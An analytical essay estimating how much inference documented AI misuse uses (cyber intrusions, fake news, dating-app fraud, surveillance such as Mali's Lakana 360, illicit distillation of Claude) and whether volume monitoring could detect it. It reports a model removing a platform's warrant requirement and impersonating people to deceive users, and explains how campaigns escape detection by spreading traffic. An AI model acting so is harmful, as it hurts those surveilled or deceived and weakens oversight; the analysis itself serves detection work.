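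Cost is another reason to doubt the upper estimate of 22 billion tokens a day. At Zero Energy's price, that many tokens would cost about $51,000 a day. A state could afford that, but it seems extravagant for 30 targets. If the group had used as many tokens on each target as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, the whole campaign would have used about 2.2 billion tokens and cost around $5,000. The models of 2025 were much weaker, so they would have wasted more tokens, but actual use was probably closer to 2.2 billion in total than to a sustained 22 billion a day.

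### Agents left running

By 2026, groups with far fewer resources than a state were working in much the same way. Anthropic's September report describes several operations in which agents attacked many victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. One criminal group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. If the attack on each company used as many tokens as the median Zero Energy run, the total would again be 2.2 billion tokens, or 0.001% of the reference provider's volume over the four days. A criminal in another group collected login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. One French-speaking activist, relying entirely on stolen access keys, attacked 42 targets over a month and got into at least 14.

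The clearest case of agents running unattended comes from a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and some of its agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Separately, thirteen agents collected material on a schedule from websites, including public American military and government pages, and other software summarised and scored it.

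Anthropic gives no token counts for these agents, so the estimates here use the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy, which was about 4.7 million tokens an hour, or 114 million a day. Thirteen agents working at that pace without a break would use 1.5 billion tokens a day. This is probably too high, because the real collectors ran on a schedule and mostly downloaded pages. One agent searching for flaws at the same pace would use 3.4 billion tokens in a month, which would cost about $7,900. If it found a dozen possible flaws, each would have taken around 285 million tokens.

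| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Tokens | Share of one day at the reference provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of one tool | The 112-step agent's night of work | 9.5 million | 0.00002% |
| One intrusion into a hardened network | Measured: median for GPT-6.2 Astra | 73 million | 0.0002% |
| Thirteen standing agents, one day | Assumes the Zero Energy pace without a break | 1.5 billion | 0.004% |
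| Thirty targets, whole campaign | Assumes one median Zero Energy run each | 2.2 billion | 0.005% |
| Three requests a second, one day | Assumes 23,000 tokens per request | 6 billion | 0.015% |
| Three requests a second, one day | Assumes 86,200 tokens per request | 22 billion | 0.06% |

These estimates leave out most of what an attacker might do with the stolen data, which could take far more inference than the attack itself. The activist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. A model reading all 26 gigabytes would process 6.5 billion tokens, if the data were all text at roughly four characters per token. Another of the groups stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider. On the same assumptions, one terabyte would be 250 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the reference provider's daily volume. Agents rarely need to read all the data, because they can write an ordinary program to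 find the passwords or card numbers they want, and running that program takes no inference. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did analyse some of the stolen data itself. Anthropic noticed that it was taking in much more text than it wrote, although that is true of most agents.

### Short intrusions

A long, automated campaign is not necessarily the most harmful one. Anthropic writes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found. The Russian-linked group, whose members chose every target, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

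Serious intrusions can also be quick. In one of the criminal cases, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At the Zero Energy pace, that would use about 14 million tokens and cost around $33. A group would need to carry out nearly 1,600 intrusions of that size in one day to use as much inference as the upper estimate for the 2025 campaign.

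## How much do influence operations, fraud and mass surveillance use?

Most documented cases of propaganda, fraud and surveillance used very little inference, though each of these activities can involve millions of people. The amount depends mainly on whether the model has to do separate work for each person. A false news story takes the same inference to write whether ten people read it or ten million. But a scammer who uses a model to talk to victims needs new text for each one, and a government that wants a daily file on every citizen needs a new summary per citizen per day.

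### Writing for an audience

An influence operation tries to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. The most prolific of the nine operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report was a network that the company traced to a French advertising agency. It used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some articles were original, and others were real news stories rewritten with a political slant, sometimes with opposite slants for different readers.

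A rewrite might need 1,000 tokens for the source article, as many again for the instructions and a little more for the new version, so the average human request of 3,500 tokens is a reasonable size to assume:

8,913 × 3,500 ≈ 31 million tokens

The 112-step agent uses that many tokens in a little over three nights, and the reference provider processes them in about a fifteenth of a second. At $2.30 per million tokens, the price of the Zero Energy runs, the articles would cost about $72. The real cost was probably several times higher, because articles contain a larger share of newly written text than an agent's requests do. That would be a few hundred dollars, roughly the cost of 70 domain names.

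An operation in Bangladesh used even less. One person ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which had Claude write fake Bengali news supporting the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is 100 batches. If each batch used as many tokens as an average human request, the total would be 350,000 tokens. Even if the program made a separate request of that size for each of the 3,300 items, the total would be under 12 million. The operator spread the work over 29 accounts, so each account handled three or four batches on average.

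### Why more text brings few readers

Anthropic rates influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond where it was first published. The network with 8,913 articles reached Category Two, because Anthropic found no sign that the articles spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. The Bangladeshi operation, with a thirtieth as many stories, reached Category Three. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic reached Category Four with a single account, because a local FM radio station broadcast the material every day.

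Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps people produce more content and translate it better, but they still have to get it in front of an audience in a way that seems credible. Each fake account needs a plausible history and has to avoid removal by the social media company. A Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia managed about a thousand such accounts, and its software "warmed up" each one for a while before use and kept changing its internet address. None of that takes much inference. Posting ten times as much from the same accounts would mostly reach the same few followers, and might get the accounts banned.

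Later cases fit this explanation. A Russian network called Rybar used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports OpenAI's view that the impact depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination than on the AI-generated content. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, describes a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. Its operators used AI to write posts promoting the institute, but they needed no inference for academic work on its website that OpenAI found they had copied and attributed to the wrong people.

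In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russians were active in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and fake material was a minority of the work. They also ran a false research center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the center published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

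One of their schemes may have reached further than any other influence operation OpenAI has found. The Russians said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, the Polish press picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers in response. The deception could have required only a few letters. The Russians also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

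The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered their articles to small and midsize publications. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The same people used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. If each article took 50 requests of average size for a human user to draft, polish and pitch, 100 articles would use 17.5 million tokens over 15 months.

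The articles do show that AI can help with distribution. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. But the benefit came from the quality of the text, and the campaign needed only about 100 good articles. OpenAI judged overall that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

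The audiences in these cases were also small because Anthropic often finds an operation while its makers are still setting it up, and it banned several before they could gain a following. Some might have grown otherwise. But reaching a larger audience would not take many more tokens unless the operators also began talking to people individually.

Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to Claude. The operation also analysed 51,944 archived messages from such conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. If each of those messages had taken a separate request, the total would be about 180 million tokens, nearly six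 times the estimate for the 8,913 articles.

### Fraud by conversation

The clearest figures for live conversation come from a network of dating apps that Anthropic examined in April 2026. A Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Users had a limited number of messages and bought coins to get more. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people:

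2.36 million × 3,500 ≈ 8.3 billion tokens

That is about 0.0015% of what the reference provider processes in two weeks. The request size of 3,500 tokens is again an assumption, but it suits this kind of conversation. It could consist of 1,500 tokens of standing instructions and 50 earlier messages of 40 tokens each.

Each user received up to 94 messages, or about seven a day, which would take roughly 330,000 tokens per person. The 31 million tokens used for the fake news network's articles would have kept only about 94 of these users in conversation for two weeks. So live conversation uses far more inference than propaganda per person reached, and its total use grows in proportion to the number of victims.

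The total is still unremarkable for a business. It averages 590 million tokens a day, about twice the rate of a customer that uses 100 billion a year, and Google alone had more than 2,000 enterprises using over 100 billion a year. At the Zero Energy price, the inference would cost about $19,000, or 76 cents per user, but the true cost may have been a few dollars per user because chat is less heavily cached than agentic work. A fraud with this pattern of use would have to talk to about 17 million people at once to reach 1% of the reference provider's volume.

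Other limits would probably stop the studio from growing that far. It had recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to handle live video calls and follow users back on social media. At that ratio, 4,700 personas would need about 1,600 people. The studio also had to find users, get its apps past Apple's and Google's reviewers, and collect payments.

The fraud would have been hard to detect from the text of the conversations. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, where users know they are talking to a machine, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, possible harm came up in the model's reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but the model still replied in character.

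Claude was also only part of the system. A small model from another company suggested replies for the human workers to send, and a third model made profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise warns that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. A provider that adds up all the requests it receives from one fraud operation may therefore still undercount the operation's total AI use.

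Many scams still rely mostly on human workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to support investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams. Another Cambodian group, which targeted young men in Indonesia through a fake dating agency, combined manual prompting with automated chatbots. Neither case includes message counts. A worker who sent one request every 47 seconds, the typical human pace on OpenRouter, would use about 3.2 million tokens in a 12-hour shift. A compound with 1,000 such workers would use 3.2 billion tokens a day, or 0.008% of the reference provider's volume. This estimate is probably too high, because workers spend part of a shift reading, waiting and typing their own replies.

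### Watching some people

The surveillance operations Anthropic describes mostly watched people a government had already chosen. One Chinese contractor used Claude to score foreign news articles and posts by political sensitivity and turn them into briefings for officials. Its system handled 15 to just over 30 articles a day. At 3,500 tokens each, 30 articles come to 105,000 tokens, not much more than one average agentic request.

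Reading posts in bulk takes more inference, but batching keeps it manageable. An Iranian security unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Separately, a commercial surveillance vendor gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. At 25 per request, the Iranian unit's tweets would need about 6,200 requests, or 22 million tokens. The unit may have used fewer tokens, since an ordinary program can work out who replies to whom.

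The busiest office in the report monitored Catholics, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong and other religious groups for the Chinese state. It produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts. If it produced 5,000 a month and each took one agentic request of average size, it would use about 14 million tokens a day.

These numbers are low partly because people have to act on the results. The Iranian unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, or about 18 a day. A security service can generate far more reports than that, but it needs officers to read them and to question and follow the people they describe. This kind of surveillance can seriously harm thousands of people while using less inference than a small software company.

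### Watching everyone

A system that covers a whole population is different because the model would have to process data about people no officer has picked out. The nearest documented case is Lakana 360, a platform built for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Claude removed the warrant requirement from that part of the platform at the developer's request.

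The dossiers are written on request, so ordinary use need not be heavy. A thousand a day, each as large as an average agentic request, would take 86 million tokens. Suppose instead that the service wanted a short daily summary for every SIM card, with 3,500 tokens covering both the data that the model reads and the summary it writes:

25 million × 3,500 = 87.5 billion tokens a day

That is 0.2% of the reference provider's volume and about four times the upper estimate for the 2025 cyber campaign, and it would continue every day the system ran. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Mali does this. The estimate excludes transcribing phone calls, which a separate speech model would do.

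| Scale of surveillance | Assumption | Tokens a day | Share of the reference provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| News monitoring by one contractor | 30 articles, 3,500 tokens each | 105,000 | 0.0000003% |
| One busy investigations office | 5,000 reports a month, 86,200 tokens each | 14 million | 0.00004% |
| 1% of Mali's SIM cards | 3,500 tokens each | 875 million | 0.002% |
| All of Mali's SIM cards | 3,500 tokens each | 87.5 billion | 0.2% |
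| A country with a billion SIM cards | 3,500 tokens each | 3.5 trillion | 9% |

The row for 1% of SIM cards is probably closer to what a government would do. Ordinary programs can search messages for keywords and track who calls whom, so the language model would only need to read the messages of people those programs select. A government that summarized everyone's messages in a country with a billion SIM cards would use more than three times as many tokens as the "top companies" in Pichai's May speech. It would also have little reason to send that data to a foreign AI company.

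### Building a system and running it

Mali's finished platform runs entirely on the customer's own computers with local models and does not send its data to an AI company. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to design and program it. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the subscriber's development work on Claude but did not affect the platform already in use.

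Building a surveillance system takes little inference compared with running one across a population. If the consultant completed five 112-step agent jobs every working day for six months, the 650 jobs would use about 6.2 billion tokens, at 9.5 million tokens each. The hypothetical system that summarises every SIM card would use that much in about an hour and 40 minutes. The provider could see the consultant's usage, which included the design documents and code, but none of the usage from running the system.

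A system built with AI may need no inference to run. An Iranian unit used Claude to write a browser extension, disguised as a tool for prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users in bulk. The extension is an ordinary program, so it can copy a million profiles without sending a request to a model. The same is true of the dashboards that the Turkish company built to manage fake accounts in Malaysia.

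The dating-app studio used Claude for both purposes, which is why a message count is available for its case. It needed a model that could hold a convincing conversation for weeks, and it reached Claude through Chinese resellers, although Anthropic does not offer its models in China. A state intelligence service has stronger reasons to run its own model. It wants to keep its data secret, it can pay for the hardware, and it doesn't want a foreign company to be able to switch the system off. Summarising call records is also easy for a model, so a weaker one would do almost as well.

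### What small models can do

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how many chips someone would need to cause several kinds of harm with a model run on their own machines. Puri, who works at RAND, an American policy research organisation, considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which fit on fairly cheap hardware.

Puri broke real cases down into pieces of text, speech or images that a model could generate, measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each piece took on an Nvidia V100, an old data-center chip, and added the pieces up. Because nobody knows exactly how long the emails would be or how large a model they would need, Puri repeated the sum many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Puri then multiplied the upper bounds by ten to allow for work such as researching victims, and divided the lower bounds by ten to allow for more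 efficient software.

| Simulated campaign | Real case behind it | What the models generate | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Theft of over $46 million from Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Political botnet | About 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams that imitate a relative | One spoken reply of 10–30 tokens | 1–2 seconds |
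| Fake nude images for blackmail | The DeepNude app of 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

Most of the estimated ranges fell within what a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip can do. Ten V100s would exceed the upper bound for every campaign, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

The rule for converting tokens to FLOP gives a similar answer for text. The largest botnet would write 10 million tokens, which would take a 30-billion-parameter model 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A chip performing 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 33 minutes. In practice it would take longer, because the model also has to read its instructions and chips are less efficient when generating text one token at a time, but the campaign has at least 15 days.

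The study shows that generating the content takes little compute, but not that the campaigns would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, but cites some evidence that they are, at least for persuasion. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. Persuasive messages still have to reach readers, though, and the simulated botnet starts with its accounts already in place. The email fraud scenario also assumes that the attacker already controls the company accounts it needs.

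Puri also concluded that every ordinary workload in the comparison needed more compute than any of the campaigns, which seems too strong. Even the smallest version of the botnet, with 2.5 million tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model, needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP by the usual rule, while Puri's figure for a day of checking a company's email for fraud is only 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The conclusion does hold for training a recommendation system, which takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the harmful and harmless workloads overlap, a limit on compute low enough to stop the campaigns would still stop a lot of legitimate work.

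The simulated campaigns did not include mass surveillance. Puri accepts that its severity grows with scale, and that compute controls could therefore help against it. By the same rule as before, a daily summary for each of Mali's 25 million SIM cards would need about 200 chips continuously running a 30-billion-parameter model, or fewer than 50 running a 7-billion-parameter one. That is far more than the other campaigns need, but a government could buy or rent that many chips without using a model provider.

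## Would any known misuse stand out in a provider's total?

Known misuse would almost certainly not stand out in the total of a provider that processes 40 trillion tokens a day. The largest real operation described so far, the cyber campaign of 2025, comes to 0.06% of that volume on an upper estimate, which is probably much too high. Illicit distillation, the covert, large-scale collection of a model's outputs to train a rival model, can use several times as much inference, but even that would probably not stand out.

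### The cases side by side

The table converts the earlier estimates to tokens per day. An asterisk marks work that took less than a day or whose duration is unknown. Those rows count the whole total as one day's use, which gives the highest possible daily figure.

| Activity | Tokens a day | Share of the reference provider | Reported | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest user in the Active Site trial | 25,000 | 0.00000006% | Token total | Even use over eight weeks |
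| Iran's invented journalists | 38,000 | 0.0000001% | Number of articles | 50 requests per article |
| News monitoring by a Chinese contractor | 105,000 | 0.0000003% | Articles a day | Request size |
| Virus research grant application* | 0.2–5 million | 0.0000005–0.00001% | Duration | One message a minute, request size |
| Bangladeshi fake news* | 0.4–12 million | 0.0000009–0.00003% | Number of items | Request size |
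| Writing malware | 9.5 million | 0.00002% | Nothing | One 112-step job a night |
| Investigations of religious groups | 14 million | 0.00004% | "Thousands" a month | 5,000 a month, request size |
| Three-hour takeover of a cloud system* | 14 million | 0.00004% | Duration | Zero Energy pace |
| Influenza researcher | 0.8–21 million | 0.000002–0.00005% | "Thousands" of messages | 5,000 in three weeks, request size |
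| 35 state-linked research efforts | 20 million | 0.00005% | Number of efforts | 5,000 messages each |
| Iranian analysis of tweets* | 22 million | 0.00005% | Number of tweets | 25 per request |
| Weapons software team | 28 million | 0.00007% | Several agents at once | Three 112-step jobs a day |
| 8,913 fake news articles* | 31 million | 0.00008% | Number of articles | Request size |
| Building Mali's surveillance platform | 47 million | 0.0001% | Nothing | Five 112-step jobs a day |
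| Median Zero Energy run* | 73 million | 0.0002% | Token count | Nothing |
| Dossiers on request in Mali | 86 million | 0.0002% | Nothing | 1,000 a day |
| One agent searching for flaws | 114 million | 0.0003% | Ran around the clock | Zero Energy pace |
| Profiling an activist's contacts* | 180 million | 0.0005% | Number of messages | One request per message |
| Attack on 30 AI companies | 550 million | 0.001% | Targets and days | One Zero Energy run each |
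| Dating-app fraud | 590 million | 0.0015% | Number of messages | Request size |
| Building one Linux exploit* | 870 million | 0.002% | Cost | Price per token |
| Thirteen collection agents | 1.5 billion | 0.004% | Number of agents | Zero Energy pace |
| Scam compound with 1,000 workers | 3.2 billion | 0.008% | Nothing | Staff and pace |
| 2025 cyber campaign at its peak | 6–22 billion | 0.015–0.06% | Request rate | Request size, 24-hour peak |
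| Hypothetical: daily summary for each SIM card in Mali | 87.5 billion | 0.2% | Number of SIM cards | Everything else |
| Hypothetical: a model reads a stolen terabyte* | 250 billion | 0.6% | Size of the theft | All text, all of it read |
| Hypothetical: daily summaries for a billion SIM cards | 3.5 trillion | 9% | Nothing | Everything |

If everything listed above the three hypothetical rows happened at one provider on the same day, it would total about 30 billion tokens at the upper estimates, or 0.07% of the reference provider's volume.

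These shares are rough estimates of scale, not measurements. Most of the cases happened on Claude, but the operators of the invented journalists used ChatGPT, and the Zero Energy run was a government test of an OpenAI model. The shares would be ten times as large at a provider a tenth the size of the reference provider. Only two rows start from a token count, and both come from trials rather than real misuse. The estimates could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but most of the shares would stay below 1% even if they were a thousand times larger.

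### The distillation campaigns

In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic defines it as illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without authorization.

The largest campaign that Anthropic has measured targeted Claude's reasoning. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They saved the results as training data for Qwen. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. At the two request sizes used for the other cases, the peak comes to:

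3 million × 3,500 = 10.5 billion tokens a day, or 0.03% of the reference provider's volume

3 million × 86,200 ≈ 259 billion tokens a day, or 0.65%

Four other companies ran smaller campaigns. The shares in this table use each campaign's daily average and the same two request sizes.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Share of the reference provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
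| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | 0.01–0.35% |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 0.002–0.05% |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | 0.008–0.19% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 0.002–0.04% |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | 0.0002–0.004% |

Every campaign except Xiaomi's could have overlapped in July. If Alibaba's peak had fallen on an average day for the other three, the four together would have sent about 4.3 million exchanges that day, or 0.9% of the reference provider's volume at the larger request size.

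The campaigns have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, counted about 16 million exchanges by three companies, 13 million of them by MiniMax. Alibaba's campaign alone was more than nine times the three companies' total. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a letter from Anthropic with an earlier count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or 640,000 a day. If both Alibaba counts are complete, it averaged at least 2.2 million a day from then until the end of July, but Anthropic may have missed part of the campaign at first.

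The range from 0.03% to 0.65% is wide because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the exchanges. Alibaba targeted agentic and long-running tasks, which suggests long requests. A joint advisory that three American security agencies published in September gives some evidence for shorter ones. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, Zhipu distilled "billions of tokens" from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude would total 12 billion tokens at the smaller size and 293 billion at the larger one. "Billions" fits 12 billion better, although the agencies may have been counting different exchanges.

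Token counts also understate the computing that distillation takes, because written reasoning is output, the most expensive kind of token. If a 3,500-token exchange consists of 1,500 tokens of fresh input and 2,000 of output, its tokens would cost, on average, about ten times as much as a heavily cached agent's at OpenRouter's relative prices. If all the provider's other traffic came from such agents, and prices reflected the computing used, Alibaba's peak would take about 0.26% of the provider's computing even on the lower token estimate. That is still within the range already given.

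Some of the traffic also consisted of ordinary requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Such requests presumably rise and fall with working hours, as legitimate traffic does.

### Why a copied model can be dangerous

Distillation counts as high-consequence misuse because of what other people could do with the copied model, though much of the dispute over it is commercial. Anthropic writes that the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude "do not transfer" to a distilled model. In its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If the developer publishes the copy as an open-weight model, there may be no provider to see how people use it. Washington Examiner's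 *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

This argument is fairly weak, because a developer can add safeguards to the copied model, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting copying as a security threat. Zhipu's campaign is the best evidence for the concern. Its researchers built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws and tried to collect solutions from leading American models. According to Anthropic, they gave up on Claude Fable after its cyber safeguards degraded the results, and switched to another American company's model because they thought its safeguards were weaker. They used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

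The accused companies had not responded by July 20, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. China's Ministry of Commerce, however, issued a statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The ministry didn't address the number of exchanges in that later statement.

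Independent researchers have also had doubts. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported in July that several saw little evidence for the claims about that model. Anthropic published its detailed account two months later, but outsiders still can't check its counts because the records belong to Anthropic. The counts are the best available figures for a large misuse campaign, but they come from one side of a dispute.

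### How large a campaign must be to show

Suppose that a provider forecasts its total for each day and is usually wrong by a few percent. Let σ be the standard deviation of that error, as a share of the total, and let a campaign add a share s every day. Averaging over n days leaves s unchanged but reduces the error to σ/√n, because high days and low days partly cancel. If the provider investigates only when the average is at least z standard deviations above the forecast, the campaign shows when:

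s > zσ/√n

For a very large provider, 2% is a reasonable assumption for σ, though the real value could be higher or lower. With z = 3, about one test in 740 would give a false alarm by chance. The smallest share of the total that would stand out over 14 days is 3 × 2% ÷ √14, or 1.6%. That is about 640 billion tokens a day, two and a half times the higher estimate for Alibaba's peak.

A smaller campaign has to last longer. Rearranging the condition gives the number of days:

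n = (zσ/s)²

| Campaign, if it continued at a steady share | Share | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily summaries for a billion SIM cards | 9% | 1 day |
| Alibaba's peak, higher estimate | 0.65% | 85 days |
| Daily summaries for all of Mali's SIM cards | 0.22% | 2 years |
| 2025 cyber campaign, upper estimate | 0.056% | 31 years |
| Alibaba's peak, lower estimate | 0.026% | over 140 years |
| Dating-app fraud | 0.0015% | over 40,000 years |

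The times are so long because n is inversely proportional to the square of s, so a campaign a tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to find. A better forecast shortens them because n is also proportional to the square of σ. If σ were 1%, the 85 days would fall to 21, but the 2025 cyber campaign would still take about eight years to find.

Most of the simplifications make detection look easier than it is. A campaign exactly at the limit would be caught only half the time, and the provider would need about 240 days to catch a steady 0.65% with near certainty. The formula also treats each day's error as independent, but a popular new model or a price cut can push the total above the forecast for weeks. If each day's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, the 85 days would become about 255.

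Bans don't make the campaign much easier to see in the provider's total. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Even if the traffic had stopped completely, the total would have dropped by 0.65%, which is well within one day's ordinary error.

### Growth is larger than the campaigns

The biggest problem with the calculation is that it assumes the provider knows exactly what its total would have been without the campaign. AI use is growing too fast to forecast that exactly. OpenRouter processed 182 trillion tokens in the week of November 9, 2026, and 250 trillion in the week of November 23, which is growth of about 2.3% a day. Nearly half of its tokens for the whole year came in the last eight full weeks.

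At that pace, the reference provider's daily volume would rise by about 900 billion tokens each day. Its ordinary growth would add as much as the higher estimate for Alibaba's peak in about seven hours, and as much as the upper estimate for the 2025 cyber campaign in 35 minutes.

A small error in the forecast growth rate would look the same as a campaign in the provider's total. If the provider expected growth of 2.3% a day and the true rate were 2.315%, the total would average about 0.64% above the forecast over 85 days. No company can forecast demand that precisely, especially when a customer can start a thousand agents overnight.

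Growth in the provider's total also shrinks the campaign's share. The 85-day estimate is based on a steady share of 0.65%, but if the total grew 2.3% a day, it would grow nearly sevenfold in that time, and a campaign that stayed at 259 billion tokens a day would fall to 0.09% of it. Each new day would add less evidence than the one before. Even with the best weighting of early and late days, all the evidence together would equal only about 22 days of evidence at the original share, so the campaign would never reach the threshold, however long the provider waited.

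OpenRouter can't keep growing that fast for long. Google's API volume has grown more slowly, by 0.4% a day over the past year. At that rate, a campaign of fixed size would show in the provider's total after about 150 days if the provider had forecast the growth perfectly. Alibaba's reported campaign lasted about 100 days and was at its peak for only part of that time.

### What could show

Campaigns are easier to see in a smaller total. OpenRouter sends requests to 131 inference providers, and if they shared its 36 trillion tokens a day equally, each would process about 270 billion. The real distribution is probably very uneven, but this is a useful size for an example. At such a provider, the upper estimate for the 2025 cyber campaign would be:

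22 billion ÷ 270 billion ≈ 8%

With an error of 2%, the provider would see the campaign on the first day, since one day's threshold is 6%. But a small provider's total is probably harder to forecast, because it averages over fewer customers. If customers' use varies independently, the error grows with the square root of the reduction in size. This provider is about 150 times smaller than the reference provider, so its error would be about 12 times as large, or 24%, and the campaign would take nearly 80 days to show. The true error is probably between 2% and 24%, because some causes of variation, such as weekends and holidays, affect all customers at once.

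Even here, the result depends on the upper estimate. If the attackers used 2.2 billion tokens in total, spread over two weeks, they would add about 0.06% to the small provider's volume, which is too little to stand out.

Not every misuser can choose a small provider, either. Someone who wants to copy Claude has to send requests to Claude, although they can spread them across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that offer it. An attacker or surveillance agency that can manage with an open-weight model has far more providers to choose from. It could pick one large enough that its usage wouldn't stand out, or divide the work among several.

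A large provider can get some of the same benefit by splitting its total by model or region. Suppose all of Alibaba's traffic went to one model with 4% of the reference provider's volume. On the higher estimate, the peak traffic would be 16% of that model's tokens, and the campaign would show within four days even if the daily error rose fivefold to 10%. On the lower estimate, the peak would be 0.7%, and the campaign would take more than five years to show.

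This works best for a model with a long and steady history, but distillers tend to want the newest one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. A newly released model has no normal level to compare with. Regions can mislead too, because most of the 5,380 accounts in the network Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Dividing the total more finely also produces more false alarms. A provider that tested 1,000 combinations of model and region every day at z = 3 would get more than one false alarm a day by chance.

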